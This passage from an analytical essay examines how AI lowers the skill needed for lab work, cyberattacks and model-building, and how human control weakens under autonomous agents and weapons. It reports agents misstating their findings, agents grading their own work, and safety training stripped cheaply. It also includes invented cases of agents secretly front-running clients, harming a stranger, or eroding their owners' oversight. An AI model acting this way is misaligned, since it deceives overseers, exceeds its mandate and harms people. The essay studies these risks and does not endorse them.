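Laboratory work is also more ambiguous than a test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations as routine, and notes that earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers. A beginner in the lab has to decide which facts to give the AI, a choice that the writer of a test question has already made. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture.

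Mistakes also take longer to discover in lab work. A program that doesn't work usually fails within seconds, so a programmer can try again dozens of times in an afternoon. Someone growing cells may wait days to find out that a step went wrong, which limits how many attempts they can make in eight weeks.

Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the work itself, not from inexperience.

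### Working alongside AI in ordinary jobs

Customer support provides some of the best evidence on whether novices catch up when AI does part of the work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support workers whose company had introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months of experience who used the AI did about as well as workers with more than six months who didn't.

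The economists' explanation is that the AI had learned from past conversations which replies worked, and so passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. Nobody had written down much of this knowledge as instructions. It could spread through software because support agents do their whole job in text, which the AI can read and write. The know-how that the laboratory participants needed was partly manual skill that other people had.

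In 2023 a trial with 758 management consultants found a similar narrowing. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. But on a task the researchers had chosen because the AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

Novices did not catch up when the help was open-ended. In a trial with small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser raised the results of the better performers by about 15%, while the weaker performers did about 8% worse than similar owners without it. This may be because the stronger owners were better at telling which advice suited their business, an ability close to what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment. A customer support worker only has to decide whether a suggested reply fits the customer's question, which is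 much easier.

These studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and skilled users most when it does a well-defined piece of work that novices do badly. When users have to sort good advice from bad on their own, the gap may widen.

### From script kiddies to AI agents

Script kiddies were early users of delegated tools in computer security. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) puts most of them among the "thrill seekers", who attack computers out of curiosity or for entertainment. When one of their ready-made tools failed, they were usually stuck. An AI agent can read the error message, work out what went wrong and try something else. It therefore replaces some of the skill that operators of older automated systems still needed to recover from failures.

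Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that AI agents have sharply lowered the minimum skill needed for cyberattacks. Running traditional attack tools and interpreting their output took training, which limited how many people could use them. Researchers first tried to have AI do this work in 2023, with limited success. By 2025, some prototypes matched junior professional security testers. One existing tool became 16 to 25 times as successful when it used models released around November 2025.

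In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical skill, either one person or a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. AI helped plan the attacks and wrote much of the software. The attacker chose to do it for money, ran the operation, and gave up on well-defended targets. AI seems to have let this attacker reach many more easy targets without making the hard ones much easier.

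That result partly supports the commenter on Schneier's essay who was not worried about more script kiddies, but hundreds of organisations lacked the defences that would have kept this attacker out.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demand payments from them, some of more than $500,000. The person set the aim and gave the agent standing instructions, and the agent helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. Because Anthropic described this criminal as sophisticated, the case is better evidence that AI lets one capable person do the work of a team than that it turns a beginner into an expert.

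Skilled groups also delegate work to AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty targets. The group broke into a few of them. People stepped in at only a handful of decision points, but they still had to check the results because the AI sometimes claimed to have found things it had not.

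By July 2026, according to Happe and colleagues, AI had carried out a documented ransomware operation, in which a victim's files are locked until the victim pays, from beginning to end. In another case that month, someone used freely available software to have AI break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance on its own. It is unclear from either description how skilled the people who started these attacks were. Happe and colleagues also looked at abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar work and rarely for new kinds of attack.

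None of these cases measures uplift. Companies learn about the attackers they catch, but much less about the beginners who tried with AI and failed, or about what any of these people could have done without it.

### An attack without human help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured what AI can do in a cyberattack without human help. It tests models safely on simulated networks it builds, called *cyber ranges*. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

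AISI had planted a way in for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but did not do so in Zero Energy. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
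|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable against a network that specialists had tried to secure.

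Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave the models a goal and no further directions. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. That kind of understanding had separated the hackers of L0pht from the script kiddies.

The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do in cybersecurity, so the public could not expect the same help from them. The network had automatic protection software, but no defenders, human or AI, who could notice an intruder and respond. One built-in security feature was off, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services,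 unlike most companies' networks.

Zorz adds that the models could have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person to steer them. AISI measured what the models could do, but not how much they would help a human attacker. Still, typing in a goal takes very little skill. An expert can add almost nothing on a test that the model passes every time, but might still determine whether an attack succeeds against a network with active defenders.

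OpenAI's safety policy uses a similar idea to define its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person supplies only a high-level goal. AISI considers its own results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached it. At this level, the attack itself requires almost no skill from the user. A beginner would still have to choose a target and get hold of a model without safeguards, perhaps one that anyone can download and modify.

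Skill is only one of the barriers. Lohn notes that insiders such as disgruntled employees can do a lot of damage with little technical ability because they already have access. The extra access in Zero Energy gave the models a similar advantage, though AISI has not measured how much it mattered.

### How long the results stay true

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The change looks less abrupt across a set of 226 separate challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

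The toy model shows how both results can be true. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps. An AI model that succeeds at each step with probability 0.8 completes the attack about 1% of the time, while one that succeeds with probability 0.98 completes it 67% of the time. Because a moderate improvement at each step can raise the overall success rate this much, one model's failure at a long task is only weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

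AISI's tests became outdated quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a model from another company became the second to complete one of these simulations. Less than eight months after the first success, AISI reported that AI had defeated a hardened network, which its chief executive had expected to hold for much longer. Earlier that year, the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*.

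Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with new AI models. Hong and colleagues' trial needed four people's full attention for over a year, according to METR, and AI companies launched four new leading models during it. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. The studies of support agents and consultants are older still and used models far weaker than those of late 2026. METR also warns that such trials may underestimate how much AI can help people outside them, because many participants were still learning to use it and nobody had yet built special tools around the newest models.

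Evidence that AI fails at a task usually goes out of date faster than evidence that it succeeds. Once a model has broken into a network like Zero Energy, later models can probably do it too, until defenders find and fix the weaknesses. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, 144 of the 153 beginners failed to complete the core sequence, but those with AI had only the models of mid-2025. Better models no longer give some of the wrong advice that held them back. How far the minimum skill needed for the laboratory work has fallen since then depends on how much of the remaining difficulty came from the beginners' lack of manual skill.

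## What changes when the builder's skill can be copied or automated?

The five-premise argument treats a tool's builders as the source of its skill, and the builders of nuclear weapons were scarce and slow to train. The leading AI models also come from a small number of specialists. But other people can copy a finished model in a few hours, and in 2026 the models began to do a substantial share of the specialists' work.

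### A model is a file

A company trains an AI model on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers called *weights* until the model predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The result is a file containing the weights. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the file is a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

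OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The developer also cannot recall the copies, as with the files for printed guns.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model with a closed model's new ability within months, without the company's safeguards. The gap may differ between abilities, so it gives only a rough idea of when an open-weight model could break into a network like Zero Energy.

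Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI to follow earlier computing technologies, whose use spread widely while production stayed concentrated. Open-weight models fit this pattern. People who download one can use and modify it, but they don't get the training data, the records of failed experiments or the engineers' reasons for their choices, so they lack most of the skill needed to build the next one.

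### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A musketeer could fire a thousand shots without learning how to bore a barrel, but someone who puts a million questions to an AI model can train another model on the answers, which are samples of what the first model's builders achieved. This is called *distillation*. In its original form, the weaker model learns to match the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, so they collect questions and answers, preferably with the reasoning included, and train their own model to answer in the same way.

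Distillation saves a lot of expert labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants 100,000 worked solutions to hard problems. Experts charging $50 per solution would cost $5 million. A strong model would generate them for $5,000, at five cents each, although some would be wrong.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

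Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's view supports tighter controls, and the developers would like credit for their own work, so neither side is neutral. Distillation certainly can't be the whole explanation, because a company also needs chips, engineers and a model good enough to learn from the answers. A developer that depends heavily on a rival's answers will tend to stay behind, because it has to wait for the rival's stronger model before copying it.

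### How cheaply can someone change a model?

In March 2023 a team at Stanford University spent less than $600 training LLaMA 7B, a small model that Meta had released to researchers, to follow instructions. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Training LLaMA on them took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the original model, some 3,400 times Stanford's 24. In a small preliminary comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model.

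Other methods reduce the work further by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. In *low-rank adaptation*, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, for example, stays fixed. Training adjusts only two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and the model adds their product to the original. The full table has about 16.8 million numbers, 256 times as many as the 65,536 in the two thin tables combined.

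Someone still has to choose good training examples and check whether the model has improved, but free software automates most of the other steps, and a coding agent can run it. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

These prices are low because someone else has already paid for the original training. Small changes of this kind mostly redirect abilities a model already has, so they are much better for making it follow a new owner's instructions than for making it more capable than any existing model. Adaptation therefore lowers the skill needed to make a custom version of a model, but does little to help people build a better one than OpenAI's.

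### How much of the building AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a leading model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research. AI has taken over more of the engineering. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

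Counts of code are hard to interpret because code can be longer without being better. Thomas Kwa of METR considered an earlier figure showing that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But if each line is as good and as concise as before, he estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and Claude, rather than a second person, checked Kwa's calculations.

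Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of whole tasks AI does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT Home's *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did.

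"Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the tasks entirely without people. Because the measure has a cut-off, a small increase in Claude's share of a task can be enough to count it as newly led by AI. The jump from 1% to 26% may therefore overstate how quickly Claude's share of the work grew. Claude also graded the tasks, and it may have overrated its own contribution.

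OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

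Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's method for an earlier set of figures. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so if most of those had failed, the success rates were too high. In that earlier period, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

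### Is AI speeding up its own development?

None of these figures shows whether better models arrive sooner. METR investigated that question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

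METR placed Anthropic's models on a scale that combines many benchmarks, and estimated that they improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval assumes one way of analysing the benchmarks. Other ways give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmark tasks mostly have clear answers, and progress may be slower on work that doesn't.

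Outsiders would have trouble seeing the acceleration at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace, while the unreleased models do not fit that story. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It had no experiment in which Anthropic's researchers worked without AI for comparison. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help competitors. METR told readers where its conclusions depended on the missing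 evidence.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the two contributed equally before and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

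Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, labour must quadruple to double the rate of progress and rise ninefold to triple it. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Such reports can be unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though they used much weaker models than Anthropic now has.

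*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them proportionally more computing power to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. After accounting for the extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

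METR is confident that faster growth in *training* computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power researchers use for experiments. He infers from Anthropic's incentives that this computing power increased, so the increase may have been smaller than he assumes. If he is right, AI still caused much of the speed-up indirectly, by making more chips worth buying. A laboratory with the same AI that could not get the chips would gain much less.

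### If design skill became cheap, what would stay scarce?

Building a leading model takes chips, money, data and skilled staff, which makes AI look more like nuclear weapons than guns. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists low entry barriers among the reasons AI will be harder to govern than nuclear weapons were. The barriers are low for copying or modifying a model, but much higher for training one that can compete with the best.

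AI that does research does not remove the need for money either. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, based on what it charges customers. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year for each researcher, not counting the cost of experiments. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price, but a small group replacing skilled staff with agents would have to pay close to that price or buy its own chips.

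If AI could do all the design work, computing power would probably be the main remaining barrier. OpenAI already says this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Advanced chips, like fissile material, can be produced in very few places. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. Large data centres, like the plutonium reactors at Hanford, are hard to hide. But computing power also differs from fissile material in several ways.

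| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| When people need it | For every bomb | In large numbers for training, in much smaller numbers to run a copy |
| After use | The explosion destroys or scatters it | The same chips can train another model |
| Minimum amount | Physics sets a floor | Falls as methods improve |
| Access from a distance | Impossible | Customers can rent chips over the internet |

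Design skill gradually lowers the barrier to training a model by reducing the minimum number of chips required. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model takes 10,000 chips to train this year and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, 1,250 chips are enough to train an equally good model. A better bomb design can also save fissile material, but every bomb still needs some. Companies with many chips benefit from better methods too, so the best models can stay as expensive as ever while more people become able to train models as good as the earlier best.

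Chips are also easy to reassign. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by a further 59%. But researchers gave more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so limiting one use of the chips left the company's overall amount of training almost the same.

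### Does the skill leave people altogether?

Builders have long used machines to make other machines. Blanchard's lathe automated the carving of gunstocks, but a person still had to think of a better lathe. In interviews about the ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, people at the company credited humans with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. The interviews covered only selected ideas, so they do not show what share came from AI, but they do mean that AI's contribution is no longer limited to engineering.

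Humans still make most of the decisions about what to work on. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, and some researchers complained in the later interviews that the agents had poor research judgment. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, AI is replacing builders' implementation skill much faster than their judgment, as it did for users.

The fourth premise therefore needs a correction. Some of the skill behind a new model comes from earlier models, which learned from human writing and code but have since worked out things that nobody taught them. When an agent finds out why a training run keeps failing and fixes it, the company benefits even if nobody there learns the reason. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped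 holding its sessions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, or hoped, that bomb-making know-how would disappear with the last people who had it. An AI company's know-how could outlast its engineers because some of it is in its models' weights, and those models can help build the next one. But its engineers may get less practice, like the operators Bainbridge described in automated plants. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer had the final decision, but Claude had done the work that would have taught the engineer what was wrong.

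## Who controls the effect when no person acts at each step?

An engineer with the final say over a repair by an AI agent has some control over the repair, even if they lack the skill to make it themselves. The same is true of weapons. A rifle takes less skill to use than a longbow, but the shooter still decides whether to fire, when, and at whom. An American president with no technical skill has more control over nuclear weapons than the trained crews do.

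Whether a tool reduces its user's control depends on which steps it takes over. Gunpowder supplies the force, a step that never involved a decision. When software searches for targets and picks one, it takes over a decision, so its user may choose only the goal and when to start.

If a user orders a drone to destroy any tank in a valley, the order covers tanks the user has never seen and, in practice, anything the software mistakes for a tank. A bullet arrives within a second or two, so little can change after the shooter decides to fire. But if the drone searches for two hours, a tank's crew may surrender or refugees may enter the valley. A landmine can kill a child born after soldiers buried it. The longer a weapon works alone and the more ground it covers, the less its user knows about what it will hit, even if the weapon is simple.

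### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. Patriot crews were in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. In the United States, then, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person supervises it. Other countries may define autonomous weapons differently, since the Congressional Research Service notes that international talks have no agreed definition.

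If the operator does nothing, a system with a person in the loop doesn't attack, but a system with a person on the loop does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tired operator responds in time to 95% of a system's decisions. The first system would miss 5% of its legitimate targets. The second would carry out 5% of its mistaken attacks, even if the operator would have recognised every one as a mistake.

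These terms suit a weapon with one decision that matters far more than the rest. An AI agent may make hundreds of smaller decisions in an afternoon, and its user can be in the loop for some and out of it for others.

### Five roles for an agent's user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They use "operator" more narrowly than it is used for drones or missile batteries, to mean someone who plans the work and calls on the agent for help.

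The request is the same in all five roles. A user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent also has the same model, tools and computer each time.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on request | Plan and direct all of the work |
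| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan, change the agent's work or take it over |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable | Comment, pause the agent or request changes, but not take over |
| Approver | Does the work and picks the data, asking only for passwords and for consent to certain actions | Approve or refuse those actions |
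| Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

The differences between the roles are clearer when the agent reaches a paywalled article. A collaborator hears about the problem and decides whether the article is worth getting. An approver is asked for a password, and if there is no password, the agent continues without the article. An observer's agent works around the paywall by itself. The observer may get an equally polished report, but would have to read the log to learn that an important study was missing.

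### Is autonomy really a choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one that only does calculations run all day unattended. That is true, but they also list efficiency and cost among the things a developer must weigh, and as agents get faster, consulting the user takes up a larger share of the time needed for a task.

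Suppose an agent takes 200 actions of five seconds each, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The agent alone would finish in about 17 minutes. With the checks, the job takes 117 minutes, or seven times as long. If a better model works ten times as fast, the agent alone needs less than two minutes, but the job with checks still takes 102 minutes, about 60 times as long. The developer can still require the checks, but a competitor who drops them now gains a much larger relative speed advantage.

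In war, jamming can cut the link to a drone. A drone that has to wait for approval then cannot attack, so an army that wants it to work under jamming has to delegate the decision or use another kind of link. The Pentagon's leadership also seems to want to move quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon issued the memo exactly two months after the defense secretary proposed the command, though the memo concerns an organisation, not the design of any weapon.

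Users can also undo the designer's choice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed may be about as risky as one that needs none. Their claim is therefore more useful for reminding developers that they have a choice than for predicting what they will choose.

### How a person can be present without control

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof holds that a person controls an attack only if they understand the situation, think actively about the target and have enough time to deliberate. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu cites these conditions and doubts that automated warfare can meet them.

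The most obvious problem is that a supervisor may have too little time to decide. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor noted that some systems already gave their operators only a fraction of a second to veto an attack. She also expected one person to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines. If each of 100 drones needs a decision every ten minutes, their supervisor has six seconds per decision.

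Time, information and trust were all at issue in the Israeli army's use of Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham, quoted by Güneysu, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking its reasons or the underlying intelligence. A source told Abraham that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour.

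Checking the target's sex can catch a mistake only when Lavender has marked a woman. Any man it wrongly marked would pass, so doubling the 20-second check would have changed little unless officers used the extra time to look at the evidence. The 20-second figure comes from an unnamed source, and the Israeli military said at the time that its rules required analysts to verify targets independently. If the source was right, people approved the attacks but had very little control over whom they killed.

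Even more time and more people may not be enough to prevent mistakes. In American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, drone crews attacked people whose behaviour resembled that of known militants, often without knowing who they were. Several people usually watched the video, some from other locations, yet crews still struck weddings and other peaceful gatherings. Everyone watching saw the same pictures and could not tell from them whether they had understood the behaviour correctly.

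People also tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own, which psychologists call *automation bias*. This is partly reasonable, because checking a system that is nearly always right seems wasteful, but the user may then start approving everything. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent whose goals differ from its user's could exploit this inattention to get consent for increasingly risky actions.

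### Instructions carried out by means nobody chose

A gun gives its user essentially one means of reaching a goal, while an AI agent can choose from thousands. Suppose a bank gives an agent a sum to trade with and forbids it to use any other money. The agent runs on the bank's network, where it can see clients' orders, and finds that it can profit by buying just before a client does. A compliance officer reviews the trades every day but approves them, because a list of purchases and sales doesn't show the reason for each one. The bank chose the goal, the budget and the starting date, and it kept a person in the loop, but nobody there chose to cheat the clients or noticed that the agent was doing it.

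Switching an agent off can also fail to end the effects of what it has already done. For example, a gang might tell an agent to plan a kidnapping and show them the plan before acting on it. To test the plan, the agent rehearses it on a stranger, using hired helpers who think they are arranging a surprise party. The gang decides that the plan is too risky, shuts the agent down and deletes its records. The stranger is still in a locked room, and now nobody knows. The gang had kept the right to approve the plan but had not thought about what the agent might do to prepare it.

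Control can also fade over months. Suppose the founders of a company at first approve every decision made by an agent that runs their business. The results are good, so the agent asks them fewer questions and they review each one less carefully. Eventually they receive dividends and an occasional reassuring video call but no longer know how to change the agent's course, even though nobody decided that they should become observers.

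All three cases are invented, so they show how control could fail but not how often it does. In each, the agent follows its instructions quite closely, so a rule against disobedient agents would not have helped the clients, the stranger or the founders.

### Does long training also teach restraint?

When machines take over decisions about force, people get less practice at making them. This would be a serious loss if, as Schneier suggests, long professional training teaches restraint as well as technique. Vallor has developed this argument about soldiers and calls the danger *moral deskilling*.

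She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. Soldiers learn when to use force and when to hold back by making these decisions repeatedly, with guidance from people who already make them well. If machines make the decisions, soldiers stop learning. The people supervising the machines must then overrule judgments of a kind they have never had to make themselves, much like Bainbridge's plant operators who had never run the plant by hand.

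Vallor thinks this would be a loss even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. She also doubts that ethics courses or simulators could replace real decisions. She would prefer to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and elsewhere to use AI to give soldiers better information about what is in front of them.

Güneysu adds three ways people lose restraint, taken from the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on massacres. People may feel that an authority has already made the decision, killing may become routine, and the victims may come to seem less than human. Güneysu argues that automated targeting encourages all three, and sees early signs of moral deskilling in Israeli soldiers' conduct in Gaza, including their ridicule of the dead.

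The evidence for deskilling is thin and comes mostly from research on civilian jobs, such as a 1996 study of nursing. Vallor herself says that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question, and notes that computers have moved many workers on to more demanding tasks. Guha and Galliott call the military claim speculative, and Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled". Güneysu replies to these critics that an effect so well documented elsewhere will naturally appear in armies too. But losing practice at a procedure does not necessarily make a nurse less compassionate.

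Gaza is also a poor test of moral deskilling. Harsh rules of engagement, the distance between the two sides or a political normalisation of violence could each explain the conduct there. Güneysu mentions all three and says more research is needed. Moral deskilling should take years, but the officers who reportedly approved targets in 20 seconds had used Lavender only since the early stages of the war, so over-reliance explains their behaviour better. A more convincing study would follow similar units with and without automated targeting for several years and give both the same simulated dilemmas.

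Schneier's version has a different weakness. People who spend ten years learning a dangerous skill may have already been more patient, and they have a career to lose. If so, the training selects or deters people more than it teaches them. That would weaken the case for moral deskilling, but it would not make powerful tools safer for untrained people to use, because a tool that removes the need for training removes the selection too.

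### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Teams of agents create a further difficulty, because one agent may not see the combined effect of the others' work. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but less *aligned*, meaning that they behaved less as their developers intended.

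Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The budget allowed treatment for only 14 people, at most half of those who needed it. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

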